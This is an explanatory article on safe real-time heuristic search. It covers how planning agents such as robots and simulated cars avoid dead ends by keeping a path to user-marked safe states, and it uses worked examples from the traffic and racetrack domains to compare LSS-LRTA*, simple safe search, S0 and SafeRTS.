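# Safe real-time heuristic search: keeping an agent within reach of a safe state while it learns its way to a goal

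## What does a real-time search agent do, and why can it get trapped?

Real-time heuristic search is a family of planning methods in artificial intelligence for agents that must choose each action within a fixed time. The agent may be a mobile robot, a vehicle or a character in a video game. It has a goal and a model of what its actions do, but too little time to plan a complete route before it has to move. So it searches a small region around its current state, moves one or more steps, and searches again. Richard Korf introduced the approach in 1990, and most later algorithms follow the same basic procedure.

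An agent that moves without a full plan can enter a dead end, a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. Safe real-time heuristic search tries to keep agents out of dead ends while still respecting the time limit. Before committing to a move, the agent looks for a path to a state it has reason to believe is safe. Ordinary real-time search makes no such check, and for a long time it did not seem to need one, because the standard test problems had no dead ends.

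### The planning problem

Thomas and Ruml (2026), in *Learning, Commitment, and Completeness in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, formally define the problem with seven parts: a set of states, a function that lists each state's successors, a cost for each step, a start state, a test that recognises goal states, an initial heuristic, and a time bound. A state describes everything that matters about the situation at one moment, which for a car includes its speed as well as its position. The heuristic, written h, estimates the cost of getting from a state to a goal. It is never negative, and it is zero at every goal.

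Planners usually convert the time bound into a number of expansions, where expanding a state means generating all of its successors. A planner that performs 100 expansions per second and has a tenth of a second to decide can perform 10. Counting expansions lets researchers repeat an experiment on a different machine and get the same behaviour, but it assumes that every expansion takes the same amount of time.

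The work on safety starts from a fairly simple version of this problem. In *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, Cserna, Doyle and colleagues (2018) assume that the agent sees the full state, that time is discrete, and that each action has exactly one outcome. While the agent moves from one state to the next, the planner searches from the state where the agent will arrive, so the duration of the current action sets the deadline for the next decision.

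A real-time search agent starts moving before it has a complete plan, partly because completing one can take too long. A*, the standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, has to search all the way to the goal before the agent can take its first step. In *Learning in Real-Time Search*, Bulitko and Lee (2011) give the example of strategy games, where hundreds or thousands of units need routes at once. In one such game, *Age of Empires 2*, pathfinding took 60 to 70 per cent of the simulation time. They estimate that several orders of magnitude more agents can respond to a command when each does only a small local search instead of running A* to the end. Their agents also start without a map, so they can't plan a reliable route through terrain they haven't seen.

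The other reason is that the world may change while the agent plans. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (Thomas, Shimony and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that can take a 10-minute road or a 20-minute road. A freight train blocks the faster road from 3:20 to 3:40, so the robot should take that road if it leaves at 3:15 and the slower one if it leaves at 3:25. A planner that starts at 3:15 and spends ten minutes computing the best route for a 3:15 departure will choose the faster road, which is blocked by the time it finishes. *RT-Safe* (2026), a benchmark for embodied agents navigating simulated city streets, keeps pedestrians and vehicles moving and traffic signals changing while the agent decides, so a pedestrian can walk into the path of an action the agent chose from an earlier image.

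All this affects how to score a planner. If only the length of the route counts, A* cannot lose. Kiesel, Burns and Ruml (2015), in *Achieving Goals Quickly Using Real-time Search*, instead use goal achievement time, the time from the moment the agent receives its task until it reaches a goal:

goal achievement time = time planning + time executing − time doing both at once

Suppose A* plans for 10 seconds and then executes an optimal 20-second route, so its goal achievement time is 30 seconds. A real-time agent that plans for 0.1 seconds, then wanders for 24 seconds while it continues planning, reaches the goal in 24.1 seconds despite taking a worse route. The advantage of real-time search is this shorter goal achievement time, but any extra caution will add to it.

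### How LSS-LRTA* chooses a move

The safe algorithms mostly build on an ordinary algorithm, Local Search Space Learning Real-Time A*, or LSS-LRTA*. In *Comparing Real-Time and Incremental Heuristic Search for Real-Time Situated Agents*, Koenig and Sun (2009) developed it for agents crossing unknown terrain. They compared it with D* Lite, a leading method that repairs a complete plan as new information comes in, and found that LSS-LRTA* could do better when time was short or when the heuristic was not too misleading. LSS-LRTA* repeats a cycle of lookahead, learning and commitment until the agent reaches a goal.

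The lookahead is an A* search that stops early. Starting from the agent's current state, A* keeps a list of states it has generated but not yet expanded, called the open list or the frontier. It repeatedly expands the frontier state with the lowest f = g + h, where g is the known cost from the agent's current state to that state and h is the estimated cost from that state to a goal. Ordinary A* continues until it selects a goal, but LSS-LRTA* also stops when it has used its allotted number of expansions. The states it has expanded by then form the local search space.

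Next the algorithm corrects its estimates. For every expanded state p, it sets

h(p) ← min over successors c of [cost(p, c) + h(c)]

This equation sets the estimate for a state to the lowest total, over its successors, of the cost of reaching the successor plus the successor's own estimate. The update starts at the frontier, whose h values stay fixed, and works backwards through the local search space using a method like Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, until the equation holds at every expanded state at once. If p has no successors, h(p) becomes infinite because there is nothing to minimise over. The new values are usually better than the old ones because the search has calculated the exact cost of travelling to the frontier, so only the cost from there to the goal is estimated.

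Thomas and Ruml illustrate the effect on a small grid with an obstacle between the agent and the goal. The agent starts at a cell with h = 4.2 and expands ten cells, several of them in a pocket that looks close to the goal but has no way through. One pocket cell begins with an estimate of 1.4, a single diagonal step. Learning raises that estimate to 7.4, because the only route from the cell leads back out of the pocket and around the obstacle. Korf's original algorithm, Learning Real-Time A* (LRTA*), would have corrected only the value of the cell where the agent stood, so the pocket would still have looked close to the goal the next time the search reached it.

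Finally, the agent heads for the frontier state with the lowest f, or for the goal if the search has found one. In the original version, the agent executes the whole path before planning again. It can also take only the first step and then replan.

Committing to a whole path seems to be fine if the agent uses the time those actions take to keep planning. In a platform game, Kiesel and colleagues found that committing to the whole path was worse than committing to one action at a time, while Cserna and colleagues found the longer commitment consistently better in the two test domains described below. The difference probably lies in how each version used its time. The standard whole-path agent in the platform game did the same small amount of planning whether it was about to execute one action or many. Kiesel and colleagues also tried a version that kept planning for as long as the committed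 actions took to execute. That version did well, and Cserna and colleagues adopted it.

The commitment rule is still used outside the algorithm's original setting. *Parallel Heuristic Search as Inference for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Models* (2025) describes a robot planner for tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into position. If the planner runs out of time (for example, after three seconds) before it finds a complete path, it picks the entry on the open list with the best f, reconstructs the partial path to it, and has the robot execute the first few actions.

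The rule doesn't guarantee that the chosen frontier state leads to the goal. The algorithm's guarantees require an admissible h, one that never overestimates the true cost, so h tends to underestimate it. In an open-grid example from Kiesel and colleagues, seven cells share the same f value, but only two of them lie on the best path. Having the lowest f on the frontier makes a state worth exploring, but f doesn't measure whether the agent will be able to come back.

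### A small example

An agent is at state A, which has two neighbours, B and C. Every step costs 1. B is a dead end that leads only back to A. The goal is three steps beyond C. The initial estimates are h(A) = 2, h(B) = 1 and h(C) = 3, so B looks close to the goal, as it might if just a wall separated them. The agent can expand one state per decision, so it sees only its immediate neighbours.

| Agent at | f of each neighbour | Learned value | Next move |
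|---|---|---|---|
| A | B: 1 + 1 = 2; C: 1 + 3 = 4 | h(A) = 2, no change | to B |
| B | A: 1 + 2 = 3 | h(B) rises from 1 to 3 | back to A |
| A | B: 1 + 3 = 4; C: 1 + 3 = 4 | h(A) rises from 2 to 4 | to C, if the tie goes that way |

The agent walks into the cul-de-sac, finds that it can only go back, and raises h(B) to 3. When it returns to A, B and C are tied at f = 4. The usual tie-breaker, which favours the lower h, does not help because both have h = 3. If the agent picks C, it continues towards the goal. If it picks B again, it learns h(B) = 1 + 4 = 5 and returns to A, where f(B) is now 6 and f(C) is still 4. It then picks C, having taken two extra steps.

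The estimates have also become more accurate. The agent has learned a value of 4 for A, which is the true distance to the goal, and after the second visit h(B) = 5 is exact as well. In a larger pocket this process takes many more visits, and the agent can spend a long time going back and forth while the estimates rise. Researchers call this scrubbing. It wastes time, but the agent eventually leaves the pocket, because each round trip raises some estimate and the estimates cannot rise past the true distances.

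If we delete only the edge from B back to A, the agent still begins by comparing f(B) = 2 with f(C) = 4 and moving to B. It then expands B and finds no successors. The learning rule correctly sets h(B) to infinity. The open list is empty, so the algorithm reports failure.

If someone carried the agent back to the start at A, it would compare the infinite f it has learned for B with C's f of 4 and go to C at once. Some research on real-time search does work this way. Bulitko and Lee, for instance, return their agents to the start after each trip to the goal and measure how the route improves over repeated trials. But a robot at the bottom of a canal does not get another trial, and learning to correct its estimates for places it has already visited helps only if it can still act on the corrections.

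More lookahead would have saved the agent here. With two expansions, it would have expanded A and then B, found that B has no successors, and been left with only C on the frontier. But B could instead be the first state of a long one-way corridor to a dead end. If the corridor is longer than the lookahead and the estimates along it stay low enough, the agent still enters it. Raising the budget only means that a corridor must be longer to trap the agent.

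An agent can be in a dead end without its open list ever becoming empty. Suppose B leads only to another state, B′, and B′ leads only back to B. With one expansion per decision, the agent always has a successor to move to. It moves back and forth between the two states, raising each estimate in turn, and never reports a failure. The estimates rise without limit because no path to the goal exists.

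### The assumption behind the guarantees

The classical results about real-time search assume that a goal is reachable from every state the agent can enter, a condition called safe explorability, so they do not cover the second version of the example. Thomas and Ruml list this condition, a finite state space and positive action costs as the three assumptions behind a broad family of algorithms in the style of LSS-LRTA*. For LSS-LRTA* itself, *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* (2019) lists a finite domain, action costs above some fixed positive amount, and a consistent heuristic, meaning one whose value never drops by more than the cost of the step taken. Under such conditions the agent will eventually reach a goal, however short its lookahead, although the proofs need some care.

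Bulitko and Lee make a stronger assumption, requiring every action to have a reverse action, possibly at a different cost. The agent can then always retrace its path to the start, so if a goal was reachable from the start, it is still reachable from any state the agent has reached. Reversibility is therefore sufficient for safe explorability, but not necessary. For example, a driver who turns into a one-way street cannot reverse the move, but can return by driving around the block.

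The platform game used by Kiesel and colleagues shows the same distinction. A knight jumps from ledge to ledge through a maze, and gravity pulls it down whether or not the planner has finished. The knight cannot take back a jump once it is in the air. A bad jump may force it to make a long climb, but it may still be able to reach the goal. Safety depends on whether some path to the goal remains after the action.

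Safe explorability holds automatically on a map of fixed walls where the agent can turn around anywhere. Most of the grid pathfinding problems on which researchers had tested these algorithms are of this kind. Safe explorability fails once the state includes momentum or moving objects. Cserna and colleagues give the standard example of a robot travelling too fast towards an obstacle. Before it hits the obstacle, the robot may still have several legal actions, but none of them avoids the crash.

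Moving obstacles can also trap an agent. Thomas and colleagues analyse an agent on a straight track with an obstacle coming towards it at twice its top speed. The agent stays safe longest if it runs away and for less time if it stands still, while moving towards the obstacle is never safe. Running away only postpones the collision unless the agent reaches a goal or a side exit first. In cases like these, escape becomes impossible well before anything visibly goes wrong, so a planner that detects danger only when a state has no successors will detect it too late.

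### Two test domains: traffic and racetrack

Cserna and colleagues chose two simulated domains that break the assumption in these two ways.

The first is traffic, which resembles the video game *Frogger*. The agent has to cross a grid from the upper left corner to the lower right. At each time step it can move to one of the four adjacent cells or stay where it is. Obstacles move horizontally or vertically at one cell per step, bouncing off the edges and passing through one another. The agent knows all their velocities, so in principle it can predict where they will be. The problem is difficult because there are so many states, since each one combines the agent's position with the positions of all the obstacles. The heuristic is the Manhattan distance, the number of horizontal and vertical steps to the goal corner, which would be exact on an empty grid.

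Kiesel and colleagues introduced an earlier version of this domain. Cserna and colleagues added bunkers, which are cells where the agent can stay safely for any length of time because obstacles bounce off them. Their 100 test instances were grids of 50 by 50 cells, where each cell had a 50 per cent chance of being an obstacle's starting position and a 10 per cent chance of being a bunker. With obstacles this dense, an agent between bunkers can easily end up in a cell that an obstacle is about to enter, with obstacles about to enter every neighbouring cell as well. Stepping back to the previous cell does not return the agent to its earlier state, because the obstacles have moved in the meantime.

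The second domain is racetrack, a common test problem in planning and reinforcement learning that here stands in for autonomous driving. The walls do not move, but the agent has momentum. A state consists of the agent's position on a grid and its horizontal and vertical velocity. At each step the agent can change each component of its velocity by at most one, and only the size of the grid limits its top speed. The objective is to reach any goal cell in as few steps as possible. Cserna and colleagues used three maps with 25 starting positions on each. Every starting position was at least 90 per cent as far from a goal as the farthest cell on the map.

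A car can be in a dead end before it crashes. Suppose it travels at speed 5 along a corridor and brakes as hard as it can. It covers 4, 3, 2 and 1 cells over the next four steps, so it needs 10 cells to stop. In general, a car at speed v needs v(v − 1)/2 cells, so doubling the speed more than doubles the stopping distance. At speed 10, the car needs 45 cells. If a wall closes the corridor 8 cells ahead of the car at speed 5, the car is already in a dead end. It can still make two legal moves, to the cells 4 and 7 ahead, so a planner that looks only two steps ahead will not detect the problem.

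The usual racetrack heuristic makes this worse. It divides the distance to the goal in each direction by an estimate of the highest velocity the agent could reach in that direction, then uses the larger result. This value depends on the car's position but not its current speed. For example, a car might be moving at speed 4 toward a goal 40 cells straight ahead, with a highest achievable velocity of 10. If the car accelerates, it moves 5 cells and has 35 left, so h = 3.5. If it brakes, it moves 3 cells and has 37 left, so h = 3.7. Both moves take one step, so accelerating gives the lower f. After three steps, the car has 22 cells left if it keeps accelerating and 34 if it keeps braking, so the gap in h has grown from 0.2 to 1.2. A search that expands the lowest f first will therefore expand the fastest trajectories it can find, and the commitment rule will send the car along one of them.

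This heuristic is admissible, because no car can cover the distance faster than its highest achievable velocity allows. Given unlimited time, A* would therefore find the fastest route that does not crash. It would follow the fast trajectories as far as the wall, discard them, and turn to slower ones, all before the car moved. LSS-LRTA* cuts the search short and may stop while the wall is still beyond its frontier. The states that look best are then the ones with the most speed and the least room to slow down. In traffic the heuristic only ignores the obstacles, whereas in racetrack it favours dangerous states. In both domains, LSS-LRTA* still lost agents when it had 1,000 expansions for every action.

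## When is a state safe, comfortable or a dead end?

A real-time agent rarely has time to identify dead ends so that it can avoid them, because showing that a state is a dead end requires ruling out every path from that state to a goal. Cserna and colleagues instead have the user mark some states from which a goal is probably reachable, and the agent tries to always know a path to one of them.

### The definitions

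The user's marks come from a safety predicate, a test that the planner can run on any state. In traffic, the predicate marks every state in which the agent is in a bunker. In racetrack, it marks every state in which the car's velocity is zero in both directions. The other terms build on these marks:

- A safe state is one that the predicate marks.
- A comfortable state is either safe or one from which the agent knows a path to a safe state.
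- A safe action is one that leads to a comfortable state.
- An unsafe state is one from which no path leads to a safe state.

A state can be neither safe nor unsafe. The racetrack predicate marks no moving car as safe, but many moving cars have room to stop, so their states aren't unsafe either. Cserna and colleagues note that it may be impractical to determine whether a state is unsafe. The agent doesn't need to, because it prefers comfortable states and treats a state it has failed to check much like an unsafe one.

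*Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* changed this vocabulary in 2019. It first defines a safe state as one from which a path to a goal exists. It then introduces "explicitly safe" for states that the predicate marks and "implicitly safe" for states with a path to a marked one, and uses plain "safe" for both. The two papers' terms line up as follows:

| What is true of the state | 2018 term | 2019 term |
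|---|---|---|
| A path to a goal exists | none | safe |
| No path to a goal exists | dead end | dead end |
| The predicate marks it | safe | explicitly safe |
| A path to a marked state exists, known or not | none | implicitly safe |
| The predicate marks it, or the agent knows a path to a marked state | comfortable | none |
| No path to a marked state exists | unsafe | unsafe |

The 2018 terms separate what the user has claimed from what the agent has found, so "safe" below means that the predicate marks the state. Two of the 2019 additions are still useful. A safety proof is a path from a given state to a safe state, so an unmarked state is comfortable when the agent has a safety proof for it. A predicate is strong if a goal is reachable from every state it marks, and weak otherwise. The racetrack predicate is strong as long as walls do not cut off the goal, because a stationary car can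 set off in any direction. The bunker predicate is not guaranteed to be strong.

### Facts, labels and knowledge

Whether a state is a dead end depends only on the graph of states and the goal. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) divides the states reachable from the start into goals, dead ends and "alive" states, from which a goal is still reachable. More planning cannot change a state's class. Safety depends on the user's label, which may be wrong. Comfort depends on both the label and what the agent's search has found so far, so a state can become comfortable from one decision to the next even if the world has not changed.

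A state can therefore be both comfortable and a dead end. Suppose the agent enters a bunker in traffic, and the obstacles around it move so that it can never reach the goal corner. The bunker is then a dead end, but it is still comfortable because the predicate marks it as safe and the agent can wait there indefinitely.

A state can also be uncomfortable without being a dead end. Suppose a car at speed 5 needs 10 free cells to stop and has 12, and that it can reach a goal after stopping. Its state is not a dead end, but the planner has to expand five states, one for each step of braking, to find the stop. If it has only three expansions left, it can slow the simulated car only to speed 2. The state remains uncomfortable, and the agent will reject it if it has a comfortable alternative, even if the rejected state was on the fastest route to the goal.

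### A car that is doomed before it crashes

A one-dimensional version of racetrack illustrates the definitions. A car drives along a corridor towards a wall, but the goal is behind the car, so it has to stop before it can reverse. Each new speed sets the length of the next move, so a car at speed v needs v(v − 1)/2 free cells to stop. At speed 4, it needs 6 free cells and takes four steps.

Suppose it has exactly 6. It has three possible actions:

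| Action | New speed | Free cells left | Free cells needed to stop | Estimated steps to a stop | True steps to a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Keep speed | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | no stop possible |
| Accelerate | 5 | 1 | 10 | 5 | no stop possible |

Only braking can be a safe action, and it becomes safe when the agent finds the rest of the path to a stop. The car must then brake at every step until it comes to rest against the wall.

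With 5 free cells instead of 6, the car is in a dead end, even though all three actions are still legal. If it brakes twice, it moves 3 cells and then 2, which leaves it next to the wall at speed 2. Its lowest possible speed for the next step is 1, so every action hits the wall. If it keeps its speed or accelerates at the first step, it runs out of legal actions one step sooner. The planner can prove that the car is in a dead end by expanding five states: the starting state, its three successors and the state next to the wall.

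The column of estimates shows the safety heuristic d_safe, the estimated number of steps from a state to the nearest safe state. Planners use it to decide where to look for a safety proof, much as they use h to look for a goal. In racetrack, d_safe is the larger of the car's horizontal and vertical speeds, because the car can reduce both at the same time. This estimate is exact on an open track. In traffic, d_safe is the Manhattan distance to the nearest bunker, ignoring obstacles.

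The racetrack version of d_safe depends only on speed, so it is 4 both for the car with 6 free cells and for the doomed car with 5. It can even rank a doomed car as closer to safety than one that can stop. A car at speed 3 with 2 free cells cannot stop, but its d_safe is 3, while a car at speed 4 with enough room to stop has a d_safe of 4.

*Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* measures how large the error can get. In its test domain, Airspace, the agent moves faster the higher it flies, but obstacles fill 5 per cent of the space above altitude 1. The predicate marks altitudes 0 and 1 as safe, and d_safe is the altitude minus 1. At altitude 10, d_safe is 9, but the average path to safety took 14 steps, and 70 per cent of states had one. At altitude 19, d_safe is 18, but the average path took 32 steps, and only 6 per cent of states had one.

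These errors in d_safe cannot cause a state to be wrongly labeled comfortable, because a safety proof is an actual path that ends in a marked state, whatever d_safe estimated along the way. For this reason, the 2019 definition puts no limit on how inaccurate d_safe may be. A poor d_safe does make the planner use more expansions on each proof, and some proofs will not finish in time.

### Why safety spreads backwards more easily than danger

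When a search finds a safe state, the planner can pass the good news back to earlier states. It can do the same with dead ends, but the rule is more demanding:

comfortable(s) ← s is safe, or *some* successor of s is comfortable

dead end(s) ← s is not a goal, and *every* successor of s is a dead end

A state is comfortable if even one path leads from it to a safe state, because the agent chooses its own actions and can follow that path. In the example with 6 free cells, the planner finds the braking path and can ignore the other two actions. To show that the car with 5 free cells is in a dead end, the planner has to check all three actions.

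*Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* uses this difference to argue that an incomplete safety predicate is more useful than an equally incomplete dead-end detector. Recognising a single safe state makes every state with a known path to it comfortable, whereas recognising two of a state's three successors as dead ends doesn't establish whether the state itself is a dead end.

The rule for dead ends can also fail when states form a loop. In the earlier example, B and B′ lead only to each other. A planner that marks a state as a dead end only after proving that all its successors are dead ends will never mark either one, because each proof depends on the other. The planner can instead prove that both are dead ends by expanding every state reachable from B and finding no goal.

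A safety proof attempt can also show that states are unsafe. It may find a safe state, run out of expansions without settling the question, or expand every state it can reach without finding a safe one. In the last case, all of those states are unsafe. The 2019 paper proposes recording them as unsafe so that later searches can skip them.

Failed proofs took fewer expansions than successful ones in Airspace. At altitude 10, a failed proof took 3 expansions on average and a successful one took 18. At altitude 16, the figures were 14 and 53. This is consistent with the argument about propagation, because an agent in a dead end in Airspace soon flies into something, so the planner has few states to check. In a domain with large pockets of dead ends, it might have thousands. Storing the failures saved little in Airspace for the same reason. Repeated expansions of known dead ends made up only about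 0.5 to 2.5 per cent of all expansions, and avoiding them had no statistically significant effect on performance.

A similar contrast appears when actions have uncertain outcomes. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, call a state safe if some policy (a rule for choosing actions) is guaranteed to avoid a given set of failure states forever. By that definition, waiting in a bunker is safe even if the agent can never leave. They describe one algorithm that works backwards from the failure states, marking a state as unsafe when every action could lead to an unsafe state. Its running time grows only linearly with the size of the problem, but they found it unusable in practice because there were too many unsafe states to process. Their preferred algorithm, iPI, starts with one policy, tries to prove it safe and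 changes it only where it fails. In the best case, it checks only the states that one safe policy can visit.

### Planners that detect dead ends directly

Many planners that compute a complete plan in advance try to detect dead ends. Missing one only wastes their search time, whereas an agent that is already moving could enter it and never reach its goal. *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024) examined 128 search trees from a best-first search and found that 18 ran into dead ends, which wasted 4,431 nodes. The same paper notes that identifying dead ends is NP-complete in many environments, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

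A planner can sometimes show that a problem has no dead ends. *The FF Planning System* (2011) describes a polynomial-time test for whether actions have inverses. The test checks for the same kind of reversibility that Bulitko and Lee assume, so a problem that fails it may still have no dead ends.

Lipovetzky, Muise and Geffner (2016), in *Traps, Invariants, and Dead-Ends*, look for traps, which are conditions that stay true once they become true. If a trap conflicts with the goal, every state that satisfies it is a dead end. In one of their examples, two counters start at 1 and must both reach 3. Each action raises one counter by 1, but raising either counter to 3 resets the other to 1. The condition "at least one counter is below 3" is true at the start, and no action can make it false, so the goal is unreachable. The standard heuristic h1 does not detect this dead end because it ignores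 the resets.

The algorithm runs before the search starts. It lists every combination of up to k facts that conflicts with the goal. It then removes a combination if some action could lead from it to a state where none of the remaining combinations is certain to hold, and repeats this until it can remove no more. The remaining combinations form a trap. Here too the planner has to consider every action, since one way out is enough to break the trap. The running time grows exponentially with k, and the experiments used k = 1 and k = 2.

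The results varied widely between domains. In Sokoban, a puzzle where the player can push blocks but not pull them, traps built from single facts pruned 2,472 dead ends in a run that expanded 10,000 states and took 0.9 seconds. A more powerful heuristic, h2, pruned 2,776 but took 590 seconds, because the planner had to recompute it at every state. At about 0.06 seconds per expansion, an agent with a tenth of a second per decision could expand only one state. In peg solitaire, traps pruned nothing and h2 pruned 1,155.

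Traps built from single facts seem quick enough to compute for a real-time agent. The planner has to recompute them whenever the goal changes, but a predicate such as "the car is stationary" usually remains valid for a new goal. Cserna and colleagues treat dead-end detectors as optional. If the user has one, the planner applies it to each state it generates and discards the dead ends it finds. An imperfect detector will miss some dead ends, so the agent still needs its path to a safe state.

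An agent can also learn to detect dead ends from experience, but its training data has to include enough of them. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) reports that learned policies failed in the Spanner domain when test problems had more spanners or nuts than the training problems. The learned model could in principle represent the difference between dead ends and other states. When the researchers instead stored the policy's action probabilities in a table and calculated exact values from them during training, the resulting policy solved every test problem. They concluded that the original training had probably sampled too few dead ends.

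### Who supplies the predicate, and what if it is wrong?

In the 2018 and 2019 papers, the user writes the predicate. This is easy when a domain has an obvious resting state, such as a stationary car. *Real-Time Planning for Robots* (Cserna, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car, which must always have a plan for stopping safely. The predicate can also express a condition that has little to do with the agent's goal. Cserna and colleagues imagine a robot that hosts an exciting party but must always be able to restore the house to its previous condition by dawn.

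A predicate can miss many safe states and still work well. The racetrack predicate marks none of the states in which the car is moving, yet the agent can still find safety proofs for most sensible speeds. But if marked states are too rare, the agent has to search further for each proof, and it will reject good moves because it runs out of time to prove them safe. Cserna and colleagues expect any algorithm to struggle both to stay safe and to make progress then. If only goals are marked, finding a safety proof is as hard as solving the original problem.

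The predicate should also mark goals as safe. Suppose a racing car at speed 4 has the finish 3 cells ahead and a wall 5 cells ahead. It can reach the finish in one step by braking to speed 3, but it cannot stop before the wall, so this state is unsafe if the predicate marks only stationary cars. If the predicate also marks goals, every state with a path to a goal has a path to a safe state. If the predicate is strong as well, the unsafe states are exactly the dead ends.

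Marking an unsafe state as safe is more dangerous. Suppose the user decides that any car at speed 2 or below is safe. The doomed car at speed 4 with 5 free cells now has a safety proof, because braking twice brings it to speed 2 next to the wall, which the predicate marks as safe. The agent therefore treats its current state as comfortable, and it crashes on the step after the second brake. More planning time would not help, because the search has already found a path to a state marked safe. If the predicate marks every state as safe, every state is comfortable and the agent is no more cautious than LSS-LRTA*.

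Some later work gives the predicate a definition that the user can check. In *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events*, Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát (2020) consider an underwater vehicle that shares an area with passing ships. They define a state as safe if no sequence of outside events, such as ship movements, could turn it into a dead end while the vehicle does nothing. Domain experts still have to supply safe states, but they need not list them all. The vehicle may wait in a safe state forever, but no ship will destroy it while it waits there.

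Chrpa, Pilát and Med (2021) show how to identify safe states from a domain model in *On Eventual Applicability of Plans in Dynamic Environments with Cyclic Phenomena*. They first identify the harmful events, those that could cause a dead end. For a state that is not already a dead end, they take all the facts that are true in it and add every fact that harmless events could make true. If this combined set does not meet the conditions for any harmful event, the state is safe. The test can miss some safe states because it combines the effects of harmless events even when those effects could never occur together.

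## How does the agent keep a path to a safe state while it plans?

Within each time bound, the planner has to divide its expansions between looking for the goal and finding a path to a safe state. Cserna and colleagues tried three ways of dividing them, in algorithms called simple safe search, S0 and SafeRTS. All three keep the learning rule of LSS-LRTA*, add a check for safe states to the lookahead and, when they can, send the agent only to comfortable states.

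### Conservative search

Cserna and colleagues call an algorithm conservative if it prefers safe actions. They give a general scheme for one round of planning:

1. Expand states, starting from the agent's current state, and run the safety predicate on every state that this generates.
2. Mark all predecessors of each comfortable state as comfortable, working backwards until there are no more to mark.
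3. Commit to a safe action, if there is one.

Suppose a car is travelling at speed 3 along a clear corridor one cell wide. The goal is 40 cells ahead, and the car can reach a speed of at most 10. The planner expands the current state, which generates states with speeds 2, 3 and 4. It then expands the state with speed 2, followed by that state's successor with speed 1. This last expansion generates a state in which the car is stationary, which the predicate marks as safe. Working backwards, the planner marks the states with speeds 1 and 2 and the current state as comfortable.

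The planner has therefore shown in three expansions that braking is safe. Keeping the same speed or accelerating may be just as safe on this clear road, but the planner has not found a way to stop after either action, so the car brakes if no expansions are left.

The planner can recognise the stationary-car state without expanding it, because it applies the predicate to each state as the search generates it. Backing up comfort needs no further expansions either, since the search has already found the links between states. A* normally stores only one parent for each state, the one on the best path so far, but the back-up follows every predecessor the search has found. If two routes meet at a comfortable state, the states on both routes become comfortable.

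The agent can also commit to several actions at once without checking each one, because every state on a known path to a comfortable state is comfortable too.

In the corridor example, the planner happened to expand exactly the states that led to a stop. The scheme does not specify how to find those states, and the three algorithms differ mainly in how they do so.

### Simple safe search

Simple safe search starts each round with a breadth-first search for a safe state. It expands the agent's current state, then the states one step away, then those two steps away, and so on. This stage ends when the search generates a safe state or reaches a depth limit k, which Cserna and colleagues arbitrarily set to 10. The algorithm then uses any remaining expansions for a best-first search by f, starting from the frontier of the breadth-first search.

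After the learning step, the algorithm backs up comfort from every safe state that either search generated. To choose a move, it takes the frontier state with the lowest f and checks the path to it for comfortable states. If it finds any, the agent commits to the actions leading to the one farthest along the path. Otherwise, the algorithm checks the path to the frontier state with the next-lowest f, and so on. The check excludes the agent's current state, which is comfortable whenever any state ahead of it is. Cserna and colleagues call this rule safe-toward-best, and S0 also uses it.

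Breadth-first search expands states in every direction, so the number of expansions it needs depends on the distance to the nearest safe state. In traffic, the agent can move in four directions or wait, so after d steps on an empty grid it can be in any of 2d² + 2d + 1 cells. A complete search to depth 10 would take 670 expansions, while 100 expansions would be enough only for depth 5. But one cell in ten is a bunker. If we ignore obstacles and the edges of the grid, there is about a 92 per cent chance that a bunker lies within three steps, in which case the search generates it in at most 19 expansions.

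Checking a fast car takes many more expansions. In the corridor, the breadth-first search generates a stationary car between its 5th and 13th expansion, depending on the order in which it expands the states in each layer. On an open track the car can also steer, so it has nine possible actions at each step, and the first four layers of the search contain 1, 9, 81 and 529 states. A car at speed 4 needs four steps to stop, so the search must expand all 91 states in the first three layers and some of the 529 in the fourth before it can generate a stationary car. Most of these states have poor f values, so the agent would have little reason to visit them.

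The breadth-first stage can also finish too early to be useful. When the agent is in a bunker, waiting leads to a state in which it is still in the bunker, which the predicate marks as safe. The stage therefore ends after one expansion, having shown only that the agent can stay where it is. The remaining expansions go to the search by f, which explores towards the goal without specifically looking for the next bunker.

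### S0

S0 drops the breadth-first stage and uses the ordinary lookahead of LSS-LRTA*. It runs the predicate on every state the lookahead generates, backs up comfort during the learning step, and chooses a move by safe-toward-best. It also stores which states are comfortable, along with their h values, to avoid recomputing this in later rounds. It uses all its expansions to search for the goal and identifies safe states along the way.

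This works only if the search for the goal happens to generate safe states. In the corridor example it does so very late. The heuristic divides the remaining distance by 10, so the current state has f = 4. If the car brakes to speed 2 and then to speed 1, it moves 3 cells in two steps, and the resulting state has f = 2 + 3.7 = 5.7. If it accelerates to speeds 4 and 5 instead, it moves 9 cells, and the resulting state has f = 2 + 3.1 = 5.1. When ties go to the state with the lower h, the search expands 16 other states, all with the car moving faster, before it reaches the state with the car at speed 1.

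An S0 planner with 10 expansions would therefore generate no state in which the car is stopped, so it would find no safe action even though the road is clear. With 17 expansions it would generate such a state, but only on a path that starts with braking. The frontier states with the lowest f are all on paths that start with accelerating, so safe-toward-best would reject them one after another until it reached a frontier state on the braking path.

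The traffic heuristic is less of a problem for S0. The heuristic ignores the bunkers, but it does not favour states far from them, and a lookahead of reasonable size will usually generate a few bunkers. In tests, S0 kept agents safe more often than LSS-LRTA* in both domains, but it did not save every agent. Cserna and colleagues concluded that a planner has to search for safe states deliberately.

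### SafeRTS

SafeRTS deliberately searches for safe states, starting from states that the agent is likely to choose to enter. It alternates between exploration and proof stages. In an exploration stage, it expands states in order of increasing f, as LSS-LRTA* does. In a proof stage, it tries to prove that the frontier state with the lowest f is safe.

The proof stage is a best-first search on d_safe, so it always expands the state that seems to be the fewest steps from safety. For the car at speed 3 in the corridor, the search would expand states at speeds 3, 2 and 1, generating the stationary car on the third expansion. Steering adds no expansions if the car is travelling straight on open track, because the search ignores sideways moves that don't bring the car closer to a stop. If a wall blocks the direct way to stop, the search expands the states with the next-lowest d_safe.

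A proof for a state deep in the search is more useful than a proof for one of the agent's immediate successors. If the chosen state is eight steps away, one successful proof also makes every state on the path to it comfortable. That path also leads in the direction that currently looks best for reaching the goal.

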